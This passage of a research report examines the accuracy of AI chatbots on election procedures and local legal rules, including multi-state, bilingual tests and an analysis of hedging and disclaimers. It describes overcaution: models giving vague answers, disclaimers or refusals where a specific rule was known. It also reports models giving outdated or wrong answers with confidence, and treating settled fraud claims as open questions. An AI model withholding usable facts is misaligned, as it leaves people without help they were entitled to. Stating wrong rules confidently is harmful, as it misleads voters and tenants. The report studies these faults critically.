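Pennsylvania's dispute is about the date voters write on the outer envelope of a mail ballot. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that a missing or incorrect date alone can't disqualify an otherwise valid ballot. The losing side can usually ask a higher court to overturn such a ruling. A correct answer would therefore start by advising voters to write the date, which is safe whoever wins. It would then explain the ruling, say when it was made, and warn that it might be overturned. Voters who still have their ballots mainly need the advice, but those who have already mailed one without a date need the explanation.

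US law clearly allows only citizens to vote in federal elections, but many people believe noncitizens vote in large numbers. One of the test's prompts asked how many noncitizens "vote in Texas elections without getting caught". A correct answer includes the rule, the fact that there is no evidence of widespread noncitizen voting, and where the user can check.

Models can confuse settled questions with disputed ones. In early 2024, Claude called the allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 election "a complex political issue", according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* Several official reviews had already upheld the result, so Claude was presenting a false claim as an open question. A model makes the opposite mistake if it tells a Pennsylvanian that the date requirement is settled either way. Training a model to sound more balanced about politics would fix the second error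 but make the first more likely, and training it to sound more confident would do the reverse.

### Why old rules persist

Nevada has let people register on Election Day since 2019, but in early 2024, four of five chatbots wrongly said that registration there closed weeks before Election Day, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that a model's training ends well before polling day, but this doesn't explain errors about older changes.

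One likely reason is the amount of old text. Each election produces new voting guides and news articles, and most of them stay online. Suppose websites publish 1,000 pages about a state's registration rule at every election, and the rule changes after ten elections. After the first election under the new rule, there would still be ten old pages for each new one, and it would take nine more elections for the numbers to become equal. Many of these pages don't mention a year near the rule, which makes it hard for a model to tell the old rule from the new one. The overshadowing that Zhang and colleagues found with places might therefore also occur with years. For Nevada, the models may also have picked up other states' earlier deadlines.

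Web search has a similar weakness, because a 2022 guide to voting by mail in Arizona matches a voter's question about as well as one from 2026. The old guide may be accurate about the 2022 election, so nobody has a strong reason to correct it. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to check their own websites for outdated PDFs and pages from past elections. Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information, warns in *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026) that when an office publishes too little, models build their answers on whatever else they find.

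Another model may have written what a chatbot finds online. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that The Washington Post examined 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots, and that the false voting information in them usually came from AI-generated websites. If those sites repeat an old rule, they increase the number of pages that state it, and the recent dates on the new pages make them look current.

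Models also don't always search the web. When Anthropic gave two of its models more than 600 prompts about the midterm elections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched in response to 95% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 in response to 92%, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

### Six free models in ten states

De la Fuente and colleagues tested the default free models of six developers in June 2026, with web search on. They chose ten states: Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. For each state, they wrote 15 questions about voting procedure and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims. Seven of the procedure questions covered the same topics in every state, such as registration and identification, and the other eight covered the state's own rules. Each model received every question once in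 English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers, 1,800 of them about procedure.

Before grading these, the researchers used official websites and news about court cases and new laws to write an answer key with the deadlines and exceptions a voter would need. A language model then looked for possible mistakes in each answer, and seven analysts decided the grade. An answer was incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could still run into trouble, for example by missing a deadline or having a ballot rejected. It was outdated if it gave old dates or a superseded law as current.

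In English, 71% of the answers about procedure were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong. The table shows the percentage of accurate and complete answers for each model. Gemini's Spanish figure is a range because the researchers give only an approximate drop from its English figure.

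| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | 60–64 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63 | 40 |
| Muse Spark | 61 | 38 |
| All six | 71 | 55 |

GPT-5.5 beat Gemini in English by about eight questions out of 150, which could be due to chance. Its lead over the other four models is far too large for that. GPT-5.5 also cost about ten times as much per answer as DeepSeek, which had the most trouble with dates. A fifth of DeepSeek's English answers were outdated, and 36 of its answers treated the current election cycle as 2025.

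All six models did worse in Spanish, and incomplete answers account for about 10 of the 16 percentage points lost. On the simple question of whether one can vote by mail in a given state, the share of complete answers fell from 77% in English to 42% in Spanish. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Literal translation sometimes added confusion, for example between polling places and county election offices.

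Some of the gap may come from the model searching less. Answers without any citations were much worse than the rest, and the researchers think the model usually hadn't searched before giving them. Only a third of these answers were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were.

### The questions that went wrong most often

On four questions, at least 7 of the 12 answers (six models in two languages) were outdated or wrong. When asked about Arizona's deadline for confirming a signature, every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days in at least one language. The models often answered that the witness for a Minnesota absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Since a change in 2024, any adult US citizen can be the witness.

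An Arizonan who follows the old rule may miss the deadline, but a Minnesotan who follows the old rule still casts a valid ballot. However, a Minnesota student whose flatmates are registered in another state might conclude that no one can witness their ballot.

A question about whether Ohio voters could still vote after missing the deadline to update their address also had 7 bad answers. The models often sent voters to the wrong polling place or overstated what happens to a provisional ballot cast there. (Officials set a provisional ballot aside until they have checked the voter's eligibility.) This law isn't described as new, so its many conditions may have caused the errors.

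The Pennsylvania question had the worst result, with 9 bad answers. It asked whether officials would notify a voter who made a mistake on a mail ballot. All six models said, in at least one language, that officials could reject a ballot for a missing or incorrect date alone. De la Fuente and colleagues marked this as outdated because of the 2025 ruling. That was reasonable for June 2026, but the grade could change depending on how the courts decide.

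Another question asked directly what happens if a Pennsylvania voter forgets the date. That question isn't among the four worst, so the models presumably did better on it. Results from Utah show the same pattern more clearly. The state asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When asked specifically about the number, the models explained this in 10 of 12 answers. On three broader questions about mail voting, 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and only 4 of those explained that the signature was enough.

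A voter who doesn't know about the number won't ask about it, so tests that name the rule they are checking will tend to make models look more useful than they are in practice. An easy experiment would be to have a chatbot answer a broad question, list the specific rules its answer depends on, look up each one separately, and then correct the answer.

The differences between states suggest possible causes. In Arizona, no model got more than 70% of its answers fully right, and the best and worst models were only 23 points apart. Scores ranged from 30% to 83% in Ohio and from 27% to 87% in North Carolina. The researchers infer that current information about Arizona was hard for every model to find, while the questions about Ohio and North Carolina required more skill in handling conditions. This is plausible, but each score comes from about 30 answers, so a few questions could have produced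 much of the pattern.

Citing official sources more often didn't clearly improve models' answers. The two best models were GPT-5.5 and Gemini, and government websites supplied 95% of GPT-5.5's citations on procedure but only 38% of Gemini's. Gemini was the only one to avoid giving Arizona's old deadline in both languages.

### How far the results apply

The researchers picked these states partly because their rules had recently changed or were being disputed in court, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide. They also ran each prompt only once, so small differences between models or states may disappear if the tests are repeated.

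The researchers tested five of the six models through OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many developers' models. Voters may get different answers on a chatbot's own website, which may add instructions, account history or links to voting information. The researchers had to question the sixth model, Meta's Muse Spark, by hand in its chat window, which makes its scores harder to compare with the others.

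The share of English answers with some fault, 29%, also depends on how strict the answer key is. For example, two careful people could disagree about whether an answer needs to mention provisional ballots. The share that were outdated or wrong, 12%, is firmer because a deadline can be checked against the law.

### False claims

The models did much better with false or misleading claims. In English, they refuted 91% of these claims and agreed with only 4 of 300. In Spanish, they refuted 89% and agreed with 7 of 300. Most of the other answers took no clear position. Muse Spark gave such answers to 22% of the English prompts and Gemini to 18%.

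Refuting a claim is useful only if the claim is false, and some of the prompts were partly true. One began with illegal "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina's 9th District in 2018. This did happen, and the state ordered a new election because of it, but the prompt's conclusion that the state should no longer allow voting by mail doesn't follow. Only Grok, which got a perfect score for refuting claims overall, refuted the claim in one North Carolina question about ballot harvesting, and de la Fuente and colleagues count this against the other five models. If that was the question about 2018, a mixed answer may have been the best one.

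A language model graded these answers. Analysts checked 5% of the grades and found that between 92% and 100% of those were right. Most of the claims were well known, and journalists had already investigated them. The models did best on specific claims about past elections and worse on vaguer concerns, such as the security of voting machines. A new rumour about one county's polling places would be a harder test, because there might be no article for the model to find.

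### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries twice. In September and October 2025, it asked how to register to vote in six states and when their primary and general elections would take place. It found factual errors in 8.2% of 281 ChatGPT answers and 6.9% of 216 Google answers. In January and February 2026, it asked a wider set of questions about three states and found no errors in 402 responses.

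Part of the improvement may come from a change at Google. From about 2 February, Google often replaced its written summary with a list of links and a nine-word introduction. All 79 responses from one account with a history of browsing sites that question election results were in this form. These responses count towards the 0% error rate but contain almost nothing that could be wrong. Arizona also moved its primary from 4 August to 21 July in early 2026, so the correct answer to one question may have changed around the time of the test.

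The written answers still had gaps. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor. It mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of all its answers, but in 88.2% of its answers about where to find the nearest polling place. Election websites have an address lookup for polling places, so the chatbot has little choice but to send people there. It could also send people to these websites for registration deadlines.

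Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, summarise a larger project, which collected 151,872 answers from seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI search. The researchers took their questions from Google's search suggestions and focused on close races. In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Most of the errors therefore probably would not have kept anyone from voting.

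The 13.9% is an average across products with very different error rates. About one in three of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. OpenAI's model also did much better than Anthropic's in the June test. Because the two tests used different questions and methods, this shared result is more credible than either error rate by itself. In Spanish, 32% of attempts ended in a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. This comparison covers only four questions in three states.

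Chatbots did worse on harder tasks. When the Washington Post asked them for the congressional district of an exact address, they failed to find one 48% of the time, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong, according to Wilkins. The article's subtitle calls the first figure "a nearly 48-percent error rate", but it counts failures to find a district rather than wrong answers. If both figures are right, the chatbots named the correct district about 41% of the time and a wrong one about 11%. A wrong district is worse for a voter than none, because they may go on to read about candidates who aren't on their ballot.

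The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

### Why the figures don't form a trend

In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, ran the best-known earlier test, in which experts rated the answers of five models. Proof News reported that about half the answers were inaccurate in the view of most testers. Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows. The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) reported that it also described a nonexistent service called "Vote by Text".

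| Test | Date | Questions | Share of answers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Democracy Projects | January 2024 | Questions voters might ask, rated by experts | About 50% |
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | Registration and election dates in six states | 7–8% |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | Wider set of questions in three states | 0% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Elections in the news | Nearly 36% |
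| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | June 2026 | 150 questions on procedure in ten states | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | Voting logistics | 13.9% |

The chatbots' results in the table become nearly perfect by early 2026 and then get worse, more likely because the questions differed than because the chatbots changed. The general election is on the same day in every state, so a model can give the same answer for all of them. A question about the deadline for confirming a signature in Arizona is much harder.

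The tests also define errors differently. The 2024 result depended on the judgment of a majority of experts, who could disagree about what counted as inaccurate. States United marked an answer as inaccurate if any checkable claim in it was wrong. It recorded missing information separately, as de la Fuente and colleagues did. The 29% in de la Fuente and colleagues' headline finding combines errors with the 16% of answers that were incomplete, which makes the models look more than twice as bad as counting errors alone.

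The products tested also differed. The 2024 test used developers' interfaces, which don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn’t have all the answers*. States United used ChatGPT and Google as an ordinary visitor would see them. Models have very probably improved since 2024, but the size of the improvement can't be measured from these figures. MIT researchers studying chatbots' election answers also said it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy, according to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

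### What the companies have said and changed

Meta responded to the 2024 test by saying that Llama 2 was "a model for developers" and that the public would not use it to ask about elections. But the Los Angeles Times pointed out that public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe were using the model at the time.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced measures relevant to the test results, though neither was responding to the tests. On 20 October, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that voting information from Democracy Works was now live in ChatGPT across languages in the US. Democracy Works compiles registration rules, deadlines and voting locations with state and local officials and watches for changes during the election period. This should help with outdated rules in particular, because someone is responsible for replacing old deadlines.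 The announcement came four months after the June test, so GPT-5.5's 89% doesn't include any benefit from this information.

Anthropic said in April that Claude's website would show a banner linking to TurboVote, a voter service run by Democracy Works, when users asked about registration, polling places or election dates. The banner lets voters check an answer but doesn't correct it, and someone who has just read "five business days" stated with confidence may see no reason to click. The June test accessed Claude through OpenRouter, where the banner wouldn't have appeared.

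Models newer than those in the June test include GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon and Muse Spark 1.3 Max. They may do better on the same questions simply because more pages now describe the 2024 and 2025 changes. A fair repeat of the test would therefore keep the June prompts, update the answer key, and add questions about rules that changed in the last few months. It should also run each prompt several times in the public chatbots, where voters would see the banners and the Democracy Works information.

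## Hedging, disclaimers and refusals

A model that is uncertain about Arizona's deadline can avoid giving the old one by giving none. It can answer that deadlines vary, add a disclaimer that it isn't a lawyer, or decline to answer. One explanation for this vagueness is safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid harmful answers. If that explanation is right, models have learned some local rules that they leave out of their answers, and more legal text in pretraining won't reduce the vagueness.

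### Caution as a tone

Suppose a rater compares two answers to a New York tenant's question about a deposit. One gives the 14-day deadline, and the other says that deadlines vary and recommends a lawyer. The rater would have to look up the statute to check the first answer, but can see at a glance that the second is careful. If raters often prefer careful answers, training makes such answers more likely even when the model knows the deadline. The model learns to use careful wording for legal questions, but it doesn't learn to save that wording for when it is unsure, because the ratings didn't depend on how sure it was.

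Written scoring rules could have the same effect. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models handle requests for information, has a criterion for advice about the user's own life. An answer scores 0 if it gives personal, high-stakes guidance with neither a disclaimer nor a referral to a professional, and 1 if it has a prominent and specific disclaimer. The score depends on the stakes but not on whether the guidance is right, so an answer with a wrong deadline and a good disclaimer would pass, though it might lose points on another criterion. WildSEEK is a test rather than training material, but a developer who rewarded answers by a similar rule would teach the model to add disclaimers by topic.

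### What the companies ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. In the October 2025 version, a model asked about law, medicine or money should inform the user "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". It should also add a short disclaimer, a recommendation to seek professional help, or both.

This doesn't require vagueness about a deposit. A deadline in a statute is information, while telling a tenant whether to sue is closer to advice. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks whether to buy a stock, and a reply that says only that the model isn't a licensed adviser counts as a violation. But the boundary is hard to learn from examples. In another, a model is marked down for telling a dizzy user only "You have orthostatic hypotension". A model trained on cases like that might also avoid saying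 "Your landlord has missed the deadline", even when the tenant has given every fact needed to be sure.

Under a separate rule in the Model Spec, the model should express doubt whenever this would or should change what the user does, and more explicitly when the stakes are high. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A tenant who reads "please check with a lawyer" can't tell whether the model was following the rule that depends on the topic or the one that depends on doubt.

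OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bind its customers rather than its models. They forbid customers to build or offer tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, an earlier version prohibited using the services to provide such advice and named legal advice as an example. The article describes the wording as a way of shifting liability to users.

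After OpenAI updated the policies in October 2025, rumours spread that ChatGPT could no longer give legal advice. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports OpenAI's reply that the model's behaviour hadn't changed. The policies are therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI trains its models. They could still make answers vaguer if, for example, a housing charity instructs its chatbot for tenants to stay general in order to comply.

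Anthropic's guidance opposes vagueness more openly. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and list poor answers to legal questions "out of excessive caution" among the faults to avoid. They also worry about how narrow rules generalise. A model trained always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn more generally to put protecting itself from blame ahead of users' needs. They present this as their current understanding of training and report no experiment on it.

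These documents show what the companies want, which may differ from what training produces. Shany points out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic explains little about how it uses the constitution in training. It also gives only broad examples of its more specific guidelines, such as where to draw lines on legal advice. Outsiders therefore can't tell what Claude's training included about a question like the tenant's.

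### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also train models to do well on tests, most of which discourage vagueness by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues show that under this scoring a model should always guess, however unsure it is, because a guess might earn the point and carries no penalty.

Suppose a model is tested on the tenant deposit deadlines of all 50 states. It knows 30 of them and has no idea about the other 20, each of which has five plausible values. If it answers "I don't know" to those 20, it scores 30. If it guesses, on average it scores 34 and gives 16 wrong deadlines. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum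 and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) presents a later version of the argument that such scoring rewards guessing.

Training can make a model specific in one part of an answer and vague in another. Accuracy tests reward giving a specific number, while raters and policies reward careful wording around it. A model can do both by telling the New York tenant, "The landlord has 21 days. I'm not a lawyer and rules vary, so please confirm this locally." The number is wrong, but the model states it without doubt, and the same disclaimer would have followed the right number.

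In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found that when anonymous users asked five open models harmless questions about safety, such as why not to mix bleach and ammonia, 91% of the answers included a safety caveat. On a separate set of factual questions, 75% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Because the two results come from different questions, the study doesn't show both habits in a single answer.

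Routine disclaimers may even make a wrong answer seem more credible. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that AI products often repeat disclaimers regardless of topic, confidence or risk, and that users may take them as signs of honesty instead of as warnings.

### Has safety training made answers vaguer?

No known study compares a model's answers about local rules before and after safety training. The closest evidence comes from medicine and general knowledge.

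In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) describe tests from early 2025 in which they put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted as a disclaimer any statement that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. This decline suggests that safety training doesn't inevitably add disclaimers.

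The decline is less smooth than it looks. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of nine models from 2024, had a rate of 57.2%, which accounts for most of that year's average. Sharma and colleagues also did not count recommendations to see a doctor, which may be the more common form of caution. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models and found that 85% recommended a professional, while only 11% included a disclaimer about the model's qualifications.

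*Curbside Chatbots* also varied who was asking. For the same cases, the models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers but in 66% of answers to clinicians. The difference is sensible, since clinicians are themselves professionals. But a model's knowledge of a case presumably does not depend on who asks, so the recommendation is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty.

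Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 charts of how well GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The match was good after pretraining and worse after reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for preferred answers. This suggests that post-training can make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. But the charts show the model's internal probabilities, not the wording of its answers, and they don't separate the effects of safety training from those of other post-training.

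The tests of local rules described earlier offer little evidence that models are generally vague. In Feng's Medicaid test, GPT-5.6 Sol often gave a wrong number instead of withholding one, although asking for a number makes a model more likely to give one. Wang and Suresh got many generic answers, but their prompts didn't name the place. De la Fuente and colleagues counted hedged answers together with incomplete ones, so their results don't show how often a model withheld a rule it could have stated correctly.

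A developer of an open model could settle the matter by testing each stage of the model, from the end of pretraining to the final version, on every state's deposit deadline. Suppose the final version gives no deadline for Wyoming. If the pretrained version reliably gives the right one, later training hid knowledge that a tenant could have used. If the pretrained version gives a different number each time, later training correctly taught the model to abstain. Counting vague answers would not distinguish these cases. To isolate the effect of safety training, the developer would also have to train a version without it.

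Outsiders could run a simpler test on a commercial chatbot by asking for the deadline once as a worried tenant and once as someone filling in a table of state deadlines. If the right number appears only in the table, the model has learned it, but something about the tenant's question keeps it out of the answer.

### A test for a useful hedge

A hedge is useful if it appears on a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and puts a disclaimer on 90% of both its right and its wrong answers. The disclaimer then appears on 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. A tenant who sees it has an 18 in 90, or 20%, chance of reading a wrong answer, the same as before seeing it.

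Now suppose the model hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. It hedges on 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones, so a hedged answer is wrong 60% of the time. Of the 80 answers without a hedge, 8 are wrong, or 10%. The tenant now has a good reason to check the first kind of answer and rely more on the second. In general,

odds of an error given a hedge = odds of an error × (h_w / h_r)

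where h_w is the share of wrong answers with a hedge and h_r is the share of right answers with one. In the second example, the odds rise from 20:80, or 0.25, to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is 60%. When the ratio is 1, the hedge carries no information, however often it appears.

Hedging only weakly passes the test on the factual questions that Sadi and colleagues used. They took 142 questions from standard tests and asked each one in full and again with a key detail removed. The models hedged on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, a ratio of 2.2. About 44% of answers were wrong overall, compared with 64% of those with a hedge and 40% of those without. A hedge was therefore a useful sign that an answer might be wrong, but answers without one were only slightly more reliable than average.

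Sadi and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.56, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more doubtful wording than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 would mean that the wording is no better than chance at telling wrong answers from right ones. The result fits earlier work they cite, including a 2024 paper by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues on models' reluctance to express uncertainty. Only two of the 142 questions concerned law, and the study left out the commercial models most people use.

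A test for local rules should calculate the ratio within each state as well as overall. Suppose a model hedges on every answer about Wyoming and on none about California. If it makes more errors about Wyoming, the overall ratio will look good, but the hedges won't help a tenant in Wyoming tell which answers to doubt.

The model should also attach the hedge to the doubtful part. "The deadline is 14 days, but I'm not sure that covers rent-stabilized flats" gives a New York tenant something specific to check. When a model is unsure about a significant portion of its answer, the Model Spec recommends a qualifier of this kind, either near the relevant part or at the end.

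### When to answer at all

Whether a model should give a doubtful deadline depends on how much a right answer helps and how much a wrong one harms. Let a right answer be worth b, let a wrong one cost c, and count no answer as zero. If the model is right with probability p, answering is worth p × b − (1 − p) × c on average. This is above zero when

p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, so that c = b, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, so that c = 9b, the threshold is 90%. A model that is 70% confident in a deadline should give it in the first case, where answering has an expected gain of 0.4b, and withhold it in the second, where answering has an expected loss of 2b.

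The same calculation applies to the trade-off from the start of the report, where training for caution changed 80 right and 20 wrong answers into 55 right, 5 wrong and 40 vague ones. If a vague answer is worth nothing, the total value was 80b − 20c before the training and 55b − 5c after it. The training helps only if c is more than about 1.7 times b. With c = b, the total falls from 60b to 50b. With c = 9b, it rises from −100b to 10b.

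Kalai and colleagues propose building such thresholds into tests. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) In the 50-state example, even a penalty of 1 would cut the guessing model's average score from 34 to 18, below the 30 points for admitting ignorance.

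"Why Language Models Hallucinate" considers it impractical to set penalties for wrong answers by real-world harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Any stated confidence threshold, even an arbitrary one, would let a test reward models for declining to answer when they are too unsure. A company that runs a chatbot for tenants still has to choose a threshold for its own users, which requires some estimate of the harm.

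The threshold works only if the model's confidence is accurate for the place in question. The model in the earlier example gives every answer a stated confidence of 90%, but is right about 98% of the time for California and 82% for Wyoming. With c = 9b, each answer brings Californians an average gain of 0.8b and Wyomingites an average loss of 0.8b. With equal numbers of both, these cancel out, so a developer who looked only at the overall average would think the threshold was exactly right. Agreement across repeated answers could give a better estimate of confidence, though it has the weaknesses described earlier.

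Counting no answer as zero is also a simplification. If the model declines but links to the right statute, the tenant still gets something worth a, and the threshold rises to (a + c)/(b + c). With c = b and a = 0.4b, the threshold rises from 50% to 70%. But if a tenant who gets no answer gives up on the deposit, a is negative, and at a = −0.4b the threshold falls to 30%. A refusal with a good link should therefore get a different score from a refusal without one.

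A hedged answer can leave some of the decision to the user. A tenant who only wants to know when to send a reminder might act on a deadline that is 60% likely to be right, while one who is about to sue should look it up first. This works only if the wording reflects how sure the model is. By default, OpenAI wants its models to use conversational phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages, so a user may not be able to tell 60% confidence from 85%.

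### Evasion and unsettled law

Sometimes "the law is unclear" is the right answer, as in the dispute over whether New York's 14-day rule protects rent-controlled tenants. A model that is highly confident a rule is disputed should describe the dispute as plainly as it would give a deadline. Such an answer isn't a hedge, because a checker can mark it right or wrong.

An evasive answer is usually true anywhere, so a checker can replace the state's name with another and see whether the answer is still true. If it is, the answer contains nothing specific to the first state. A good answer about undated mail ballots in Pennsylvania would not be true of Ohio, because it would describe a ruling on Pennsylvania's date requirement.

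The Model Spec draws a similar distinction in an example about a company takeover. A user asks why one company wants to buy another. OpenAI accepts an answer that describes the reported reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed them. It rejects an answer that states a reason as fact, and also one that dismisses everything as speculation.

The Model Spec also lists different causes of uncertainty, and most of them apply to local rules. A model may not remember the deadline, may have learned an old one, may not know where the tenant lives, or may be describing a point that no court has settled. It should look up the current law in the first two cases and ask the user in the third. The law itself is unsettled only in the fourth. If the model says "it's unclear" in all four cases, the user can't tell whether a search would help.

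Testers can measure this by labelling each question in the answer key as settled or disputed on a given date, then comparing how often the model calls a rule disputed in each group, using the same ratio as for hedges. A model that calls every rule disputed would get all the disputed questions right but have a ratio of 1. If it instead presented every rule as settled, it would correctly treat California's 21-day rule as settled but fail to tell a rent-controlled tenant in New York that the rule there is disputed.

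## Who suffers from the errors and who notices them

The benefit of a right answer and the harm of a wrong one often fall on different people, but the rule for when a model should answer, p > c/(b + c), treats them as if they fell on the same person. If a chatbot wrongly tells a New York landlord that a deposit isn't due for another week, the landlord keeps money owed to the tenant. The tenant is the error bearer, the person who suffers the consequence of a wrong answer. An error bearer may be the user, someone the user is helping, or someone who has never used a chatbot. The harm also depends on whether anyone can catch the error before it affects the error bearer.

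### Professionals who can check

When a defendant never responds, a court may enter a default judgment for the plaintiff. Someone at the court should first check that the plaintiff's papers meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an assistant that makes a first check and quotes the passages behind each recommendation so the reviewer can verify it. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement. On requirements that involved searching many documents, the assistant cut errors by up to 62%.

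*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) reports a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers, who help people apply for public benefits. Seeing the chatbot's answers to hypothetical client questions raised the caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 40% on average, and by more on difficult questions. Nava, which built the chatbot, ran the evaluation with university researchers, so an independent replication would be useful.

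Both tools cite their sources, and both groups of users had relevant training. But the errors harm people other than the users, either a defendant who isn't in court or a family that misses out on food benefits. Users can protect these people only by reading the cited source.

### Laypeople who act on the answer

People with their own legal problem have a stronger reason than a caseworker to check an AI's answer, but they are less able to. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI on a real legal matter. Only 17.3% reported checking the advice independently. In 15 posts, the writer had compared several models, which won't catch an error the models share, such as the outdated answer about undated Pennsylvania ballots that all six models gave in the June voting test. In 30 discussions, the writer asked other Reddit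 users to assess the advice while there was still time to act on their comments.

Some writers may have checked without mentioning it. JUSTICE asked people directly and found that only 6% of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. Both results could be right, since a tenant may talk to a friend or read a website without verifying the deadline.

A layperson may also leave out a fact that changes the answer. For *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other undergraduates read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then wrote requests for advice from memory. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important, and the others included 68.1%, although their messages were almost as long. The sample is small, but the problem is familiar. A New York tenant who doesn't know that rent stabilization matters won't mention it or notice if the answer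 omits it. According to Thomson Reuters Institute's *When Courts Meet GenAI* (2026), people who represent themselves in court may also lack the experience to see what an answer has left out.

Occasionally the user can make a company pay for the error. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It answered that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. The airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part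 of the site against another. Moffatt received 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

This case involved a company's rule rather than a law, but a tenant would need the same things to recover a loss. Moffatt found out about the error, had kept a screenshot of the answer, and was a paying customer, to whom the airline owed a duty of care. A tenant who relied on a free general chatbot may have no screenshot and may never learn the right deadline. The decision also doesn't settle whether the developer of such a chatbot owes its users the same duty.

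### People who never asked

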